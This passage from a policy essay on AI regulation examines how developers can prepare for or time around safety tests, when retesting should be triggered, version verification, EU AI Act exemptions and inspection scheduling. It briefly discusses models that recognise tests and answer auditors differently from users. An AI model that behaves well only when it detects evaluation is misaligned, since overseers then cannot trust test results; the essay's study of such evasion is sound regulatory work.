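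Hidden runs are hard to detect when they happen on the developer's own computers. Arena can count private entries because developers submit them to its website. A regulator could get a similar record by accepting only runs that outside testers start and log themselves. The specification covers only the system being tested, so changes made after the test need separate rules.

The seventh clause borrows from the European ban on defeat devices. The clause would not cover a model that had learned to recognise tests without anyone designing it to, so testers would still need to compare its answers to auditors with its answers to ordinary users. Enforcing the clause against deliberate designs would also depend on tests that differ from the ones the developer expected.

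### When the developer prepares for the test

The more exactly a rule describes a test, the easier it is to prepare for that test alone. Volkswagen's software could recognise the official test cycle because its details were fixed and known. AI developers can prepare for a test without such software, by training a model on similar questions.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from Chatbot Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when the mixture contained no Arena data and 49.9% when it contained 70%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge. That objection is fair for claims about the leaderboard, but the experiment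 is still good evidence that developers can prepare for a fixed test.

If a test covers the situations that matter, a developer that prepares for it also improves the product. Preparation becomes a problem when the test leaves some of those situations out. A rule-writer can reduce this problem by publishing a range of conditions and having the testers draw some at random. They should do so only after the developer has registered the snapshot's hash, so that it can't adapt the model to the draw. Publishing the range still gives developers fair notice of what to prepare for. Unlike choosing inspection dates at random, this method works even if the developer knows exactly when the test will take place.

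Suppose the range consists of ten system prompts, five sets of tools and four languages, or 200 combinations, and a model behaves badly in 40 of them. If the rule specifies one combination in advance, the developer can make sure the model behaves well in that one and ignore the rest. If the testers instead draw ten combinations at random, they have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 40. The developer can then improve its odds of passing only by correcting the model's behavior in more of the bad combinations, which is what the rule is meant to achieve.

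Random conditions make results harder to compare, since one developer may draw an easier set than another. Testers can keep part of the test the same for everyone and draw the rest at random, much as Europe uses both a laboratory and a road test for cars. If a model passes 95% of the fixed tasks but only 70% of random tasks of similar difficulty, the developer may have prepared for the fixed ones. Before concluding that, testers should give both sets to models whose developers had never seen the fixed tasks, because the random tasks may be harder than they look.

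## Deciding which events require a new test

Even a well-designed test covers only the model version and safeguards in use at the time, so a rule must also specify when the developer has to test again. If only one event triggers a new test, such as public release, the developer can postpone that event or call it something else. Google's "preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model" show how much can depend on a label the company chooses.

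A rule-writer can use other triggers, or several at once. Each leaves a different way out and has a different cost.

| Trigger | How a developer could avoid it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute passes a threshold | Train just below the threshold, or get more capability from the same compute | Covers some large models that pose little danger |
| First internal use | Call the use an experiment | Delays the discovery of faults through monitored use |
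| First outside access | Keep the model inside the company, or call customers testers | Makes small trials expensive |
| Change in behaviour | Make many small changes, or train for the tests that measure change | Requires regular measurement and produces false alarms |
| Change in components | Leave the change out of the log | Produces a great many log entries |
| Incident | Avoid looking for incidents, or classify them as minor | Comes after the harm |
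| Passing of time | Prepare for the known date | Repeats tests of unchanged systems and misses changes between dates |

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before the model exists, so a duty based on compute can begin early. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. But compute is a poor guide to later changes, because a developer can alter a model's behaviour a great deal with little further training. Developers could also split up their updates to avoid a compute threshold. If a rule required a new test only when a single update used more than a third of the original compute, a developer could make four updates of 30% each, more than doubling the total, without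 retesting. A rule that added up all the updates since the last test would require a new one at the second update.

Internal use and outside access need separate triggers, because a rule that covers only outside access lets a developer use an untested model internally indefinitely. Monitored internal use can reveal faults, so the rule could let a small group use the model first and require the full test before the group grows beyond, say, 50 people. A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "broad deployment".

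A trigger based on behaviour comes closest to what the regulator cares about, but the developer has to compare each new version with the last one that went through the full test. Suppose a retest is due when the share of harmful answers rises by more than five percentage points, and each update adds two points. The third update would then trigger a retest. If the developer instead compared each version with the one before, ten updates would raise the share by 20 points without a retest.

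Measuring behaviour also produces false alarms. If a developer tracks 20 independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck, an unchanged system has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Requiring a second run to confirm the same alarm cuts this to about 5%.

A duty to retest after an incident makes incidents more expensive to report. If a full test costs $400,000 and outsiders would discover one concealed incident in ten, reporting is cheaper only when the penalty for concealment exceeds $4 million. A regulator can make discovery more likely by also accepting reports from users and employees. It shouldn't treat every retest as a punishment, because some incidents, such as those with OpenAI's long-running internal model, reveal problems that existing tests missed.

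Time is the only trigger in the table that a developer cannot postpone or relabel. Its weakness is that it is not tied to changes in the system. If changes are equally likely on any day of the year, an annual test comes an average of six months after a change.

### Knowing which version the developer tested

A duty to retest is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can tell which version it tested and which one is now in service. *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement and safety reports. It also scored seven hosts, which run other companies' models for customers, on four questions about what they disclose.

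All nine model companies offered model names that included a version or date, and seven published numerical safety results. But none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service was the one described in the safety report. Even when a service returns a dated model name with its answer, outsiders must rely on the company for that name's accuracy.

Only Anthropic named a fixed snapshot that it had evaluated and that customers could use, and *Silent Updates* counts even this as partial. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but for some dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst a model could do, but some scores therefore don't describe the model on sale.

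Product names are an especially weak basis for a retest duty. Over 19 months, DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat. A rule requiring a test for every new name would have required no test after the first release. Outsiders could follow these changes because DeepSeek published them, but none of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

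The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Microsoft Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Whichever company makes the change should therefore have to retest the model, and a host that removes a filter shouldn't be able to rely on the developer's test.

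The model host Replicate identifies each version it runs by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. This is strong evidence that fixed, checkable versions are technically possible, although a company that keeps its weights secret would still need a trusted outsider to compare the hashes.

One person assigned all the scores in the study. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them, but didn't score the companies independently. Small differences in the ranking, such as OpenAI's 23 points against Cohere's 22, therefore mean little. The finding that no company allowed outside verification is firmer, because the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording a zero. But it covers only what outsiders can see, and a company may keep much better records internally.

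### Matching the response to the change

*Silent Updates* proposes three triggers, each with a different duty:

- A capability trigger requires a full new evaluation. It applies when scores on a set of benchmarks shift by more than a fixed amount, when refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or when a new dangerous capability appears.
- A drift trigger requires the developer to update its documentation. It applies when the system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold.
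- A component trigger requires a log entry within a fixed time. It applies when the developer changes parts such as the system prompt, filters, tools, computing budget or the routing that decides which model answers a request.

The paper's numerical thresholds are only illustrations. A regulator would have to decide which changes in behaviour matter and how large they must be to require a new test.

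The proposal makes frequent changes practical, but a developer that removes a safety filter would at first only have to log the change. A full evaluation would follow only if somebody then measured refusals. A rule-writer can link the log to the evaluation by requiring a short automated test after every logged change, and a full evaluation if the short test shows a large enough difference.

Suppose a developer makes 50 such changes a year, and a full test costs $400,000 while a short one costs $2,000. Running a full test after every change would cost $20 million. If the developer instead runs the short test after every change, and only two changes call for a full test, it pays $100,000 for the short tests and $800,000 for the full ones, or $900,000 in total. A rule requiring a full test after every change would give the developer a strong reason to make fewer changes, including repairs, or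 to leave some out of the log.

Developers can prepare specifically for the short test, as they can for any fixed test. The researchers suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem. Private questions would help most if they looked like ordinary use.

Outsiders also need permission to ask these test questions. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products. The paper proposes legal protection for good-faith, non-commercial research if the researchers disclose their methods and notify the company within a fixed period. For checks on strategic timing, that period should begin after the test, because a company with advance notice would know which questions to watch for.

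### A fairness audit one year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how well an audit result survives such changes. The study, published that November, used 248,400 calls to language models over 13 months. Each model acted as a venture capital investor and decided whether to fund a startup and how much to invest. Within each comparison, the pitch was the same and only the founders' names and universities differed.

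The main measure was how much the models preferred founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua to founders from three less prestigious universities. This preference suited the study because it was large and appeared in every model, so a change would be visible. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair.

The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it from the access route the study used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name.

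GPT-4.1 still preferred founders from the elite universities, but the average difference fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Relative to the spread of the amounts, the preference was about four fifths of its former size. This decline is statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation, but not under the stricter approach of treating the 36 founder names as the units. A joint test of all nine measured effects, including those of gender and origin, does find a change even under the stricter approach. A repeat of the test five weeks later found almost the same preference for elite universities, so short-term variation seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

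The cause is unknown because the 2025 records didn't include the name the service reported for the model that answered. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model, or the requested name may have led to a different model.

The replacement models also preferred founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor, tested a year later, funded them about 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement. A retest therefore has to cover more than the measure the old model failed on.

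Facchini concludes that changes to the model, rather than a fixed schedule, should trigger new audits. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. AI companies promise at most six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, and some promise none, so an employer could hold a valid audit of a model that has been retired. In the two cases where the study could compare the promised notice with what happened, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six, although OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons.

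The argument against relying on the calendar alone is convincing, but the same data show that relying on announced changes is not enough either. GPT-4.1 began to behave differently without any announcement, and Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew by about a quarter within five weeks under the same reported model name. A rule that waited for a retirement notice or a new name would have missed both changes. The study repeated its test of each model only once over the five weeks, so Claude's change may partly be ordinary variation between runs, but an employer would face the same uncertainty. The sensible rule is to retest after a known change, and after a maximum period even if no change is known. Facchini also includes a legally fixed interval among the options for regulators.

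The study covers one kind of decision, and most of its theory was developed after the first two rounds of data. These limitations matter less for the claim that three models were retired within a year, because the companies' own documents record the retirements.

### How far an old result can cover a new version

Retesting would cost less if an auditor could establish in advance which updates leave the result unchanged. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines when this is possible. In its setup, the owner gives the auditor decisions made by the current system and the set of models that may replace it. The auditor estimates how fair the current system is, then looks for models in the set that are equally fair.

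Their main measure of fairness is statistical parity. If *f* is the model, and *f* = 1 means a favourable decision, it is

| P(*f* = 1 given group A) − P(*f* = 1 given group B) |

A lender that approves 60% of men and 52% of women has a gap of eight percentage points. An update preserves the result if the new model has nearly the same gap, even if it approves different people.

Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor can reliably find such a model from a limited sample only if the set of possible updates has a limited SP dimension. Their SP dimension reflects how many different patterns of decisions across the two groups the models in the set can produce. If the set can produce every pattern on samples of any size, no finite number of observations is enough.

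For a finite set of *N* possible models, the sample that guarantees success grows in proportion to

(18/*ε*²) × log(8*N*/*δ*)

where *ε* is the error the auditor will tolerate and *δ* is the chance of exceeding it. Taken at face value, with an error of five points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 86,000 decisions for a set of 1,000 models. For a million models it gives about 136,000, so a much longer list of possible updates adds only moderately to the work. Halving the tolerated error to 2.5 points quadruples the sample. These are worst-case guarantees, and an auditor may often need fewer decisions.

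The experiments tested models much simpler than modern AI systems, and none were language models. They used two small datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on students, and replaced a basic statistical model with a small neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The paper's text reports an error of less than half a percentage point in measuring the fairness gap, but its summary for 1,000 samples lists errors of about 2.3 and 0.8 points. The experiments therefore don't establish how accurate the method would be in practice.

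The useful part for a rule-writer is the requirement that the owner declare possible updates in advance. A developer could register a range of planned changes, such as adjustments to tone or new languages, and have the auditor test examples from across the range. Later changes within the range would need only the short test, while any others would need a full one. Developers would have some reason not to declare an enormous range, because a wider one takes more work to audit. But a large language model can be retrained in a practically unlimited number of ways, so this approach suits changes to filters and settings better than changes to the weights. The auditor would also have to confirm that each update was within the declared range.

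### What Europe gives to products released early

Legal dates are also triggers, and the transitional rules determine what a developer gains by releasing a product just before one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of these rules in the AI Act. *Article 111*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the Act, gives the amended text.

| Duty | Protected if on the market before | Must comply by | Gain from releasing one day early |
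|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Two years |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Four months |
| Duties for systems classed as high-risk by their use | December 2, 2027 | A significant change of design | No fixed end |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | A significant change of design | No fixed end |

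The first two rows describe extra time, which eventually runs out for every protected provider. The last two describe an exemption that can last as long as the product does. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030. For such a system, if it is classed by its use, the exemption lasts at most two years and eight months.

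The exemption doesn't require a company to have sold the system widely. The European Union explains that once a company has lawfully marketed a single unit of a high-risk system before the date, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company could sell one copy in November 2027 and start its main sales campaign in 2028. The rule has a practical justification, since it would be odd if two identical products on the same shelf had to meet different requirements, but it makes the exemption very easy to get.

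The 2026 amendment also enlarged the group of systems that can qualify for the exemption. The duties for systems classed as high-risk by their use were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system that first goes on sale during those 16 months can stay exempt even after the new date, whereas under the old one it would have had to comply from the start. The postponement may still have been reasonable, because companies can't easily comply with standards that don't exist, but lawmakers could have moved the deadline without moving the cut-off for the exemption.

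The exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't override the Act's bans, so releasing a system early offers no protection from them. The amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, subject to conditions. These bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

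How long an exempt system stays exempt depends largely on what counts as a significant design change. *Silent Updates* finds that European rules often use terms like "material" or "substantial" change without defining when a developer must disclose or re-evaluate. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers documentation, monitoring and update reporting, but has the same weakness. The European Commission has published an indicative compute threshold for substantial modifications, but it mainly suits further training. It helps little with a new filter or system prompt, although either can change what users receive.

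The uncertainty is greater for a company that builds its product on another firm's model. Its own software may stay the same for years while the supplier replaces the model underneath. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for such a change. If the replacement counts as a significant change of design, the company can lose its exemption without having done anything. If it doesn't, the exemption covers a system that may behave quite differently from the one first sold.

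In California, a model deployed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 needed no transparency report until its developer substantially modified it. After that date, the developer's incentive shifts away from timing releases and toward describing updates as minor.

### Trucks and keels

Buyers hurry when buying early lets them avoid a stricter rule. American sales of the heaviest trucks peaked in 2006, the year before stricter engine standards took effect, and fell by almost half in 2007. Buyers expected the new engines to be more expensive and less reliable. Freight demand also weakened in 2007, so the standards explain only part of the drop.

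Shipping rules show how little a company may have to do before a cutoff date. Under the international limits on nitrogen oxides, a ship's engine standard depends on when the shipyard laid the keel or reached a similar stage of construction. A yard reaches that stage once it has assembled 50 tonnes of an identifiable ship, or 1% of its structural material if that is less. Some owners had yards start ships before stricter limits took effect in 2016 and finish them much later. Selling a single copy of an AI system before a European deadline would serve the same purpose and probably cost far less.

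A truck or ship can stay in service for decades, so an exemption for it may be worth a great deal. AI companies often replace their models within a year or two, which limits the value of exempting a single version. The value is closer to that of a truck or ship exemption when the exemption covers a whole product and still applies after the model inside it changes. A developer that rushes also takes a risk that a truck buyer doesn't, because it releases a less finished product. This doesn't prove that an AI company has moved a launch to escape a legal date, but it is a good reason not to make the exemption permanent.

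### Wording that limits the gain

A rule-writer could combine several triggers with a limited exemption:

> 1. The developer must complete the full test before more than 50 employees use a model, or before anyone outside the company other than a registered tester can use it, whichever comes first.
> 2. The developer must log every change to the weights, system prompt, filters, tools or routing within two working days, and run the short test within five.
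> 3. The developer must repeat the full test if the short test differs from the results for the last fully tested version by more than the registered margin, after any serious incident, and at least every 12 months.
> 4. A system that was available to the general public before the date this law first applies may stay in service without the full test for six months after that date.
> 5. The exemption in clause 4 ends when an event in clause 3 requires a full test. If the developer makes an urgent safety repair, it may keep the system in service and complete the test within 60 days.
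> 6. The exemption does not cover a system first made available after the bill was published.

The first clause doesn't use words like "release" or "preview" that the developer could interpret. The developer could still stay below the threshold of 50 by giving access to 49 employees at a time, so the regulator should count everyone who has ever used the model. The number 50 is arbitrary, and a much smaller company would need a lower one.

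The 12-month limit in the third clause is for changes that nobody noticed or logged. It can be fairly long because it isn't the main protection. A regulator could shorten it for systems that change often or could do serious harm.

The fourth clause limits what a developer can gain by hurrying, because it makes the exemption expire. Suppose that complying costs $2 million a year, that the product will be on sale for four years, and that releasing it early adds $1.5 million in costs from faults and repairs. A permanent exemption saves $8 million, so the developer gains $6.5 million by hurrying. A six-month exemption saves $1 million, so the developer loses $500,000. But if the product was ready anyway, releasing it early costs almost nothing, so even a six-month exemption could be attractive.

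Ending the exemption after a major change stops a developer from using an old product name to keep what is really a new system exempt. But it could discourage improvements, since a developer might leave a known fault alone to avoid a full test. The 60 days for urgent repairs reduce that risk. The developer still has to run the short test, so it can't describe a large upgrade as a repair without leaving evidence.

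The sixth clause is a look-back period. If lawmakers publish a bill in March and the law applies from the following January, companies that know the rule have ten months to release products before it applies. With the look-back, only systems already available in March get the extra six months. Anything released later must comply in January. This doesn't punish a company for releasing a product in April, but the company has to be ready by the date it knew about. A company that expects the bill could still hurry a release before March, but it would be guessing what the bill will contain.

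If lawmakers postpone the law, they can leave the cut-off in the sixth clause unchanged. Companies then get more time to prepare, but a product released during the delay gets no further exemption once the law applies.

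## Choosing when to inspect

Even when a rule requires retesting after a change, or at least once a year, the regulator must still choose the dates of all its other checks. It can publish them, draw them at random and keep them secret, or combine the two approaches. Checks on published dates are easier to organise, but the more an actor changes its conduct for the visit, the less the regulator learns. The best measurements of this effect come from air monitoring and kitchen inspections.

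### A six-day cycle seen from space

Almost nothing except the EPA's monitoring schedule repeats every six days, so a six-day pollution pattern is hard to explain any other way. Zou used 13 years of data from a satellite that passes over each area at about 10:30 every morning and measures how much particles in the air dim the sunlight. Each reading covers a 10-by-10-kilometre square, whether or not the monitor inside it is running. Near 1,193 monitoring sites, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

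To rule out other causes, Zou looked for the same gap where nobody had a reason to create one. There was none around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Zou also examined 490 closures of sites on the six-day calendar. The gap around these sites was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed. Pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have run and changed little on the others, which means that the air had been unusually clean on monitored days and normal on the rest.

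The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of breaking the rules. It was over 7% if fine-particle pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and close to zero if recent air had been clean. Factories don't usually have last month's readings, but local governments do, and the EPA judges whole counties. Zou therefore examined 6,232 public warnings in which local agencies asked people to drive less or save energy. Agencies were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That difference amounts to only about 100 warnings, too few to explain much of the gap, but it shows that the timing doesn't have to come from the polluters.

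Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. The EPA often used this more frequent schedule in dirtier areas, where polluters have more reason to time their emissions, so the small gap there is encouraging. But Zou still found a significant gap around those sites that were far from any daily monitor.

### Kitchens that know the inspector is coming

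Los Angeles County inspects restaurants and food shops without notice, one to three times a year. But many hotels, supermarkets and food courts house several kitchens, and when an inspector visits more than one on the same day, staff in the later ones may hear about it first. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared the results of 1,913 such establishments on different days. When an establishment was the only one inspected in its building that day, inspectors found 7.75% more violations than when it was one of several, or 0.28 more on an average of 3.59. They also found about 16% more of the most serious violations.

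Makofske regards this as a lower bound, because an inspector's first visit of the day is a surprise even when others follow. If inspectors always made two visits on such days, half of those visits would be surprises, and the real effect of surprise would be about twice as large.

An inspector with five kitchens to see may also look less carefully at each, which would produce the same pattern without anyone cleaning up. A later study of Las Vegas by Makofske (2021) makes this less likely to be the main explanation. It found that establishments did worse when the inspector visited them first, mainly because of violations that staff can correct quickly. A less careful inspector would presumably miss slow-to-fix violations too.

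The effect was far larger in Maricopa County, Arizona, where some establishments knew the exact time of their inspections. From May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county inspected kitchens serving vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes, by video and by appointment. Most other establishments still received surprise visits. A camera misses things an inspector on site would see, so Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, first tracked five violations that both kinds of inspection detect with a test, such as measuring the temperature of stored food. The video inspections found 53% fewer of these violations than earlier inspections had, after accounting for the change in on-site inspections elsewhere over the same period. The decrease disappeared when surprise visits resumed at these kitchens.

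Some of the 53% may instead be due to staff holding the thermometer during video inspections, since they could have pointed it at the coldest fridge. But an appointment makes that easier too, and the complete reversal afterwards suggests that any improvements were short-lived.

Inspectors found 41% fewer violations of all kinds by video than before the pandemic, but 28% more at the first surprise visit afterwards. Makofske concludes that kitchens had relaxed their efforts between appointments because they no longer expected to be caught. The pandemic may also have strained hospitals and nursing homes more than other places with kitchens, which could account for part of the increase. If Makofske is right, the announced inspections gave the county too good an impression of these kitchens and also made them worse.

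### Four visits in 52 weeks

Suppose a regulator can afford four inspections of a firm in a 52-week year. Even if it picks the four weeks at random and keeps them secret, the firm can count the visits. If the fourth comes in week 30, the firm knows it won't be inspected in the remaining 22 weeks. The fourth visit comes by week 30 in about 10% of years. Across all years, an average of almost ten weeks remain after it.

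The regulator can remove that knowledge by drawing separately each week, with a 1-in-13 chance of a visit. It still makes four visits a year on average, but next week's chance is the same whatever happened before. The chance that at least one visit falls during an eight-week lapse is then 1 − (12/13)⁸, or 47%. The table compares this with other schedules that average about four visits a year, assuming that an inspector who arrives during a lapse always notices it.

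| Schedule | What the firm knows | Chance of catching an eight-week lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Every 13 weeks, published | Every date | 0% if the firm fits it between visits |
| Exactly four secret weeks | How many visits are left | 50% if the firm chose the weeks in advance, 0% after the fourth visit |
| A 1-in-13 draw every week | Only the odds | 47% at any time |
| Four weeks without visits after each inspection, then a 1-in-9 draw every week | When it is safe | 38% right after a visit, 61% once the draws have resumed |

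With weekly draws, the number of visits varies. A firm has a 1.6% chance of no inspection all year and a 4% chance of eight or more. For a regulator with 100 firms, this hardly affects the budget, since the total number of visits will usually be within about 40 of the expected 400. But leaving a firm uninspected for a year is awkward to defend in public. To guarantee every firm at least one visit, the regulator can make all 52 draws before the year starts and, if none produces a visit, pick one week at random. A firm that reaches the last week without an inspection then knows that one is coming, but this happens to only about one firm in 600. However, a list made in advance can leak.

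### Why the regulator should bind itself

An inspector who decides each week whether to visit may be tempted to skip the visit when everyone seems to be complying. Economists study this problem with the inspection game, which is the starting point of *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015). In each period, a regulator decides whether to inspect and a firm decides whether to offend, and neither sees the other's choice. The firm gains *π* by offending undetected and loses *γ* if caught. An inspection costs the regulator *i*, and the regulator gains *y* if it catches an offender.

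If the firm always complied, the regulator would save money by never inspecting, but then the firm would start to offend. The outcome is stable only if both act unpredictably. The regulator inspects with probability *π*/(*π* + *γ*), which leaves the firm indifferent between offending and complying. The firm offends with probability *i*/*y*, which leaves the regulator indifferent between inspecting and waiting.

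Suppose the firm gains $20,000 by offending and loses $240,000 if caught, while an inspection costs $3,000 and the regulator values a conviction at $30,000. The regulator then inspects in one period out of 13, and the firm offends in one out of ten. If the firm's loss doubles to $480,000, the regulator inspects in only one period out of 25, and the firm still offends in one out of ten.

This result assumes that the regulator decides afresh each time and wants convictions. If it instead commits to inspecting in one period out of 12, with the original penalty, offending loses money on average, so the firm always complies. The regulator then pays for inspections that find nothing, which may look wasteful to whoever sets its budget. A rule should therefore fix the odds and require the regulator to carry out every inspection drawn.

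Dilmé and Garrett add a cost of starting and stopping inspections. In their model, a regulator that has just caught an offender is likely to keep inspecting for a while, so firms comply for several periods before they start offending again. A regulator that measures compliance only in the months after a well-publicised conviction would therefore overestimate it.

### When an announcement works better

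Keeping inspections secret works only if the threat of being caught and punished is large enough. The economist Edward Lazear illustrated this with speeding drivers. An early version of his argument, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), concludes that police should keep their locations secret when there are many officers or the fine is high relative to the benefit from speeding. Otherwise, announcing the locations can be better.

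In a simple example, ten patrols each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains $5 from speeding over each mile. If the patrols' locations are secret and the fine is $200, the expected fine is $20 a mile, so the driver obeys the limit everywhere. If the fine is only $30, the expected fine is $3 a mile, and the driver speeds all the way. Announcing the ten locations would at least make the driver slow down there, because a guaranteed $30 fine outweighs a $5 gain.

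The police can do better by announcing that all ten patrols are somewhere in a particular 50-mile stretch. A driver there has a 20% chance of meeting one in any mile, so speeding costs an average of $6 a mile, and the driver obeys the limit for 50 miles instead of ten. A regulator with a small budget and a capped fine could likewise announce that it will concentrate its secret visits on the season or the duty that matters most.

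Lazear's published paper, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard should know exactly what the exam will cover, because otherwise they may give up on the whole subject. The argument assumes that partial compliance has value. Driving carefully for ten miles may prevent an accident if the route passes a school, but a safety filter that a company switches on only for announced tests protects almost nobody.

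### Whether a lapse leaves traces

A speeding patrol sees only a car's current speed. Many inspections also reveal something about the past, through evidence such as records, worn equipment or product quality, which can make fixed inspection dates more attractive.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator that can learn the quality only through costly inspections. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals, because it learns little from another visit soon after the last one. If it mainly wants the firm to make an effort, the chance of a visit should be the same at all times, so that the firm never has a period when it can rule one out. A 2018 draft by Varas and colleagues combines the two approaches by having the regulator put recently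 inspected firms on one list and draw its random inspections from another.

In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) instead consider what the inspected person is supposed to achieve. In their model, someone works on a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Effort makes breakthroughs more likely and breakdowns less likely. The principal, who pays for the project, wants continuous effort at the lowest inspection cost and ends the project if an inspection reveals shirking.

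If the main task is to achieve a breakthrough, as in research, inspections should come at regular intervals. A researcher who shirks is less likely to finish, so the project will probably still be running on the inspection date. If the main task is to avoid a breakdown, as for a bank managing its risks, the chance of an inspection should be the same at all times. A bank that neglects its risks may collapse before a distant inspection, so its managers have less reason to fear that inspection than one that could come tomorrow.

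With inspections that always reveal past shirking, and shirking at least as rewarding from day to day as working, the cost of the best random schedule divided by that of the best regular one is

*m* × (1 − *m*ʳ) / (*r* × (1 − *m*) × *m*ʳ)

where *m* is the share of the payoff from permanent shirking that a person gives up by working. The number *r* compares how fast the project tends to end under work and under shirking, after allowing for impatience. If *m* is one half and work makes the project end twice as fast, random inspections cost 50% more than regular ones. If shirking makes it end twice as fast, they cost about 17% less.

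When inspections detect past shirking only some of the time, there is a stronger case for spacing visits out, because a second visit soon after the first will rarely find anything new. If the task is to avoid breakdowns, Ball and Knoepfle then recommend regular visits if the inspections are imprecise, and otherwise a mixed schedule. The mixed schedule starts with a period without inspections, then has a possible visit on a known date and a constant chance of a visit after that.

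All these results assume that evidence of shirking never disappears. But staff can clean a dirty kitchen in an hour. Ball and Knoepfle also consider the case where renewed effort removes the evidence, which they compare to cramming for an exam. If breakthroughs and breakdowns are equally sensitive to effort, and evidence disappears at least as fast as it appears, a constant chance of inspection is best. The safe weeks in a mixed schedule therefore encourage shirking only when a later visit can't uncover what happened in them.

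Regular inspection dates can also work well when firms must report their own breaches. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that periodic inspections achieve the most compliance when the regulator suspends them for a firm that has reported a breach. The model assumes that a compliant firm tends to stay compliant, so it fits a repaired machine better than a filter the firm can switch off.

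### Twelve rounds of simulated audits

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated how different audit schedules perform against different kinds of misreporting. A company reports a percentage in each of 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. It could be, say, the share of complaints the company handled properly. The simulation includes five reporting strategies:

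- Delay: the company reports the value from two rounds earlier.
- Drift: it always adds five percentage points.
- Cherry-picking: it makes five estimates and reports the highest.
- Attrition: when the true value is below 40%, it reports on 100 people instead of 1,000 and adds five points.
- Off-audit drift: it adds five points only in rounds that it expects nobody to audit.

The auditor uses one of five policies. Under the first four, it audits once, in round 5; every third round; in four random rounds that it has disclosed; or every third round with a minimum sample of 500 people. Under the fifth, escalation, it audits rounds 4 and 8, but switches to auditing every round once it sees a gap of more than four points. The table shows the average round in which the auditor first detected a misreport, over 30 runs, with rounds numbered from 0 to 11 and runs without detection counted as 12.

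| Strategy | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds, disclosed | Every third round, minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-picking | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The attrition figures come from runs that start at 30%, because the company rarely falls low enough to use that strategy when it starts at the usual 50%.

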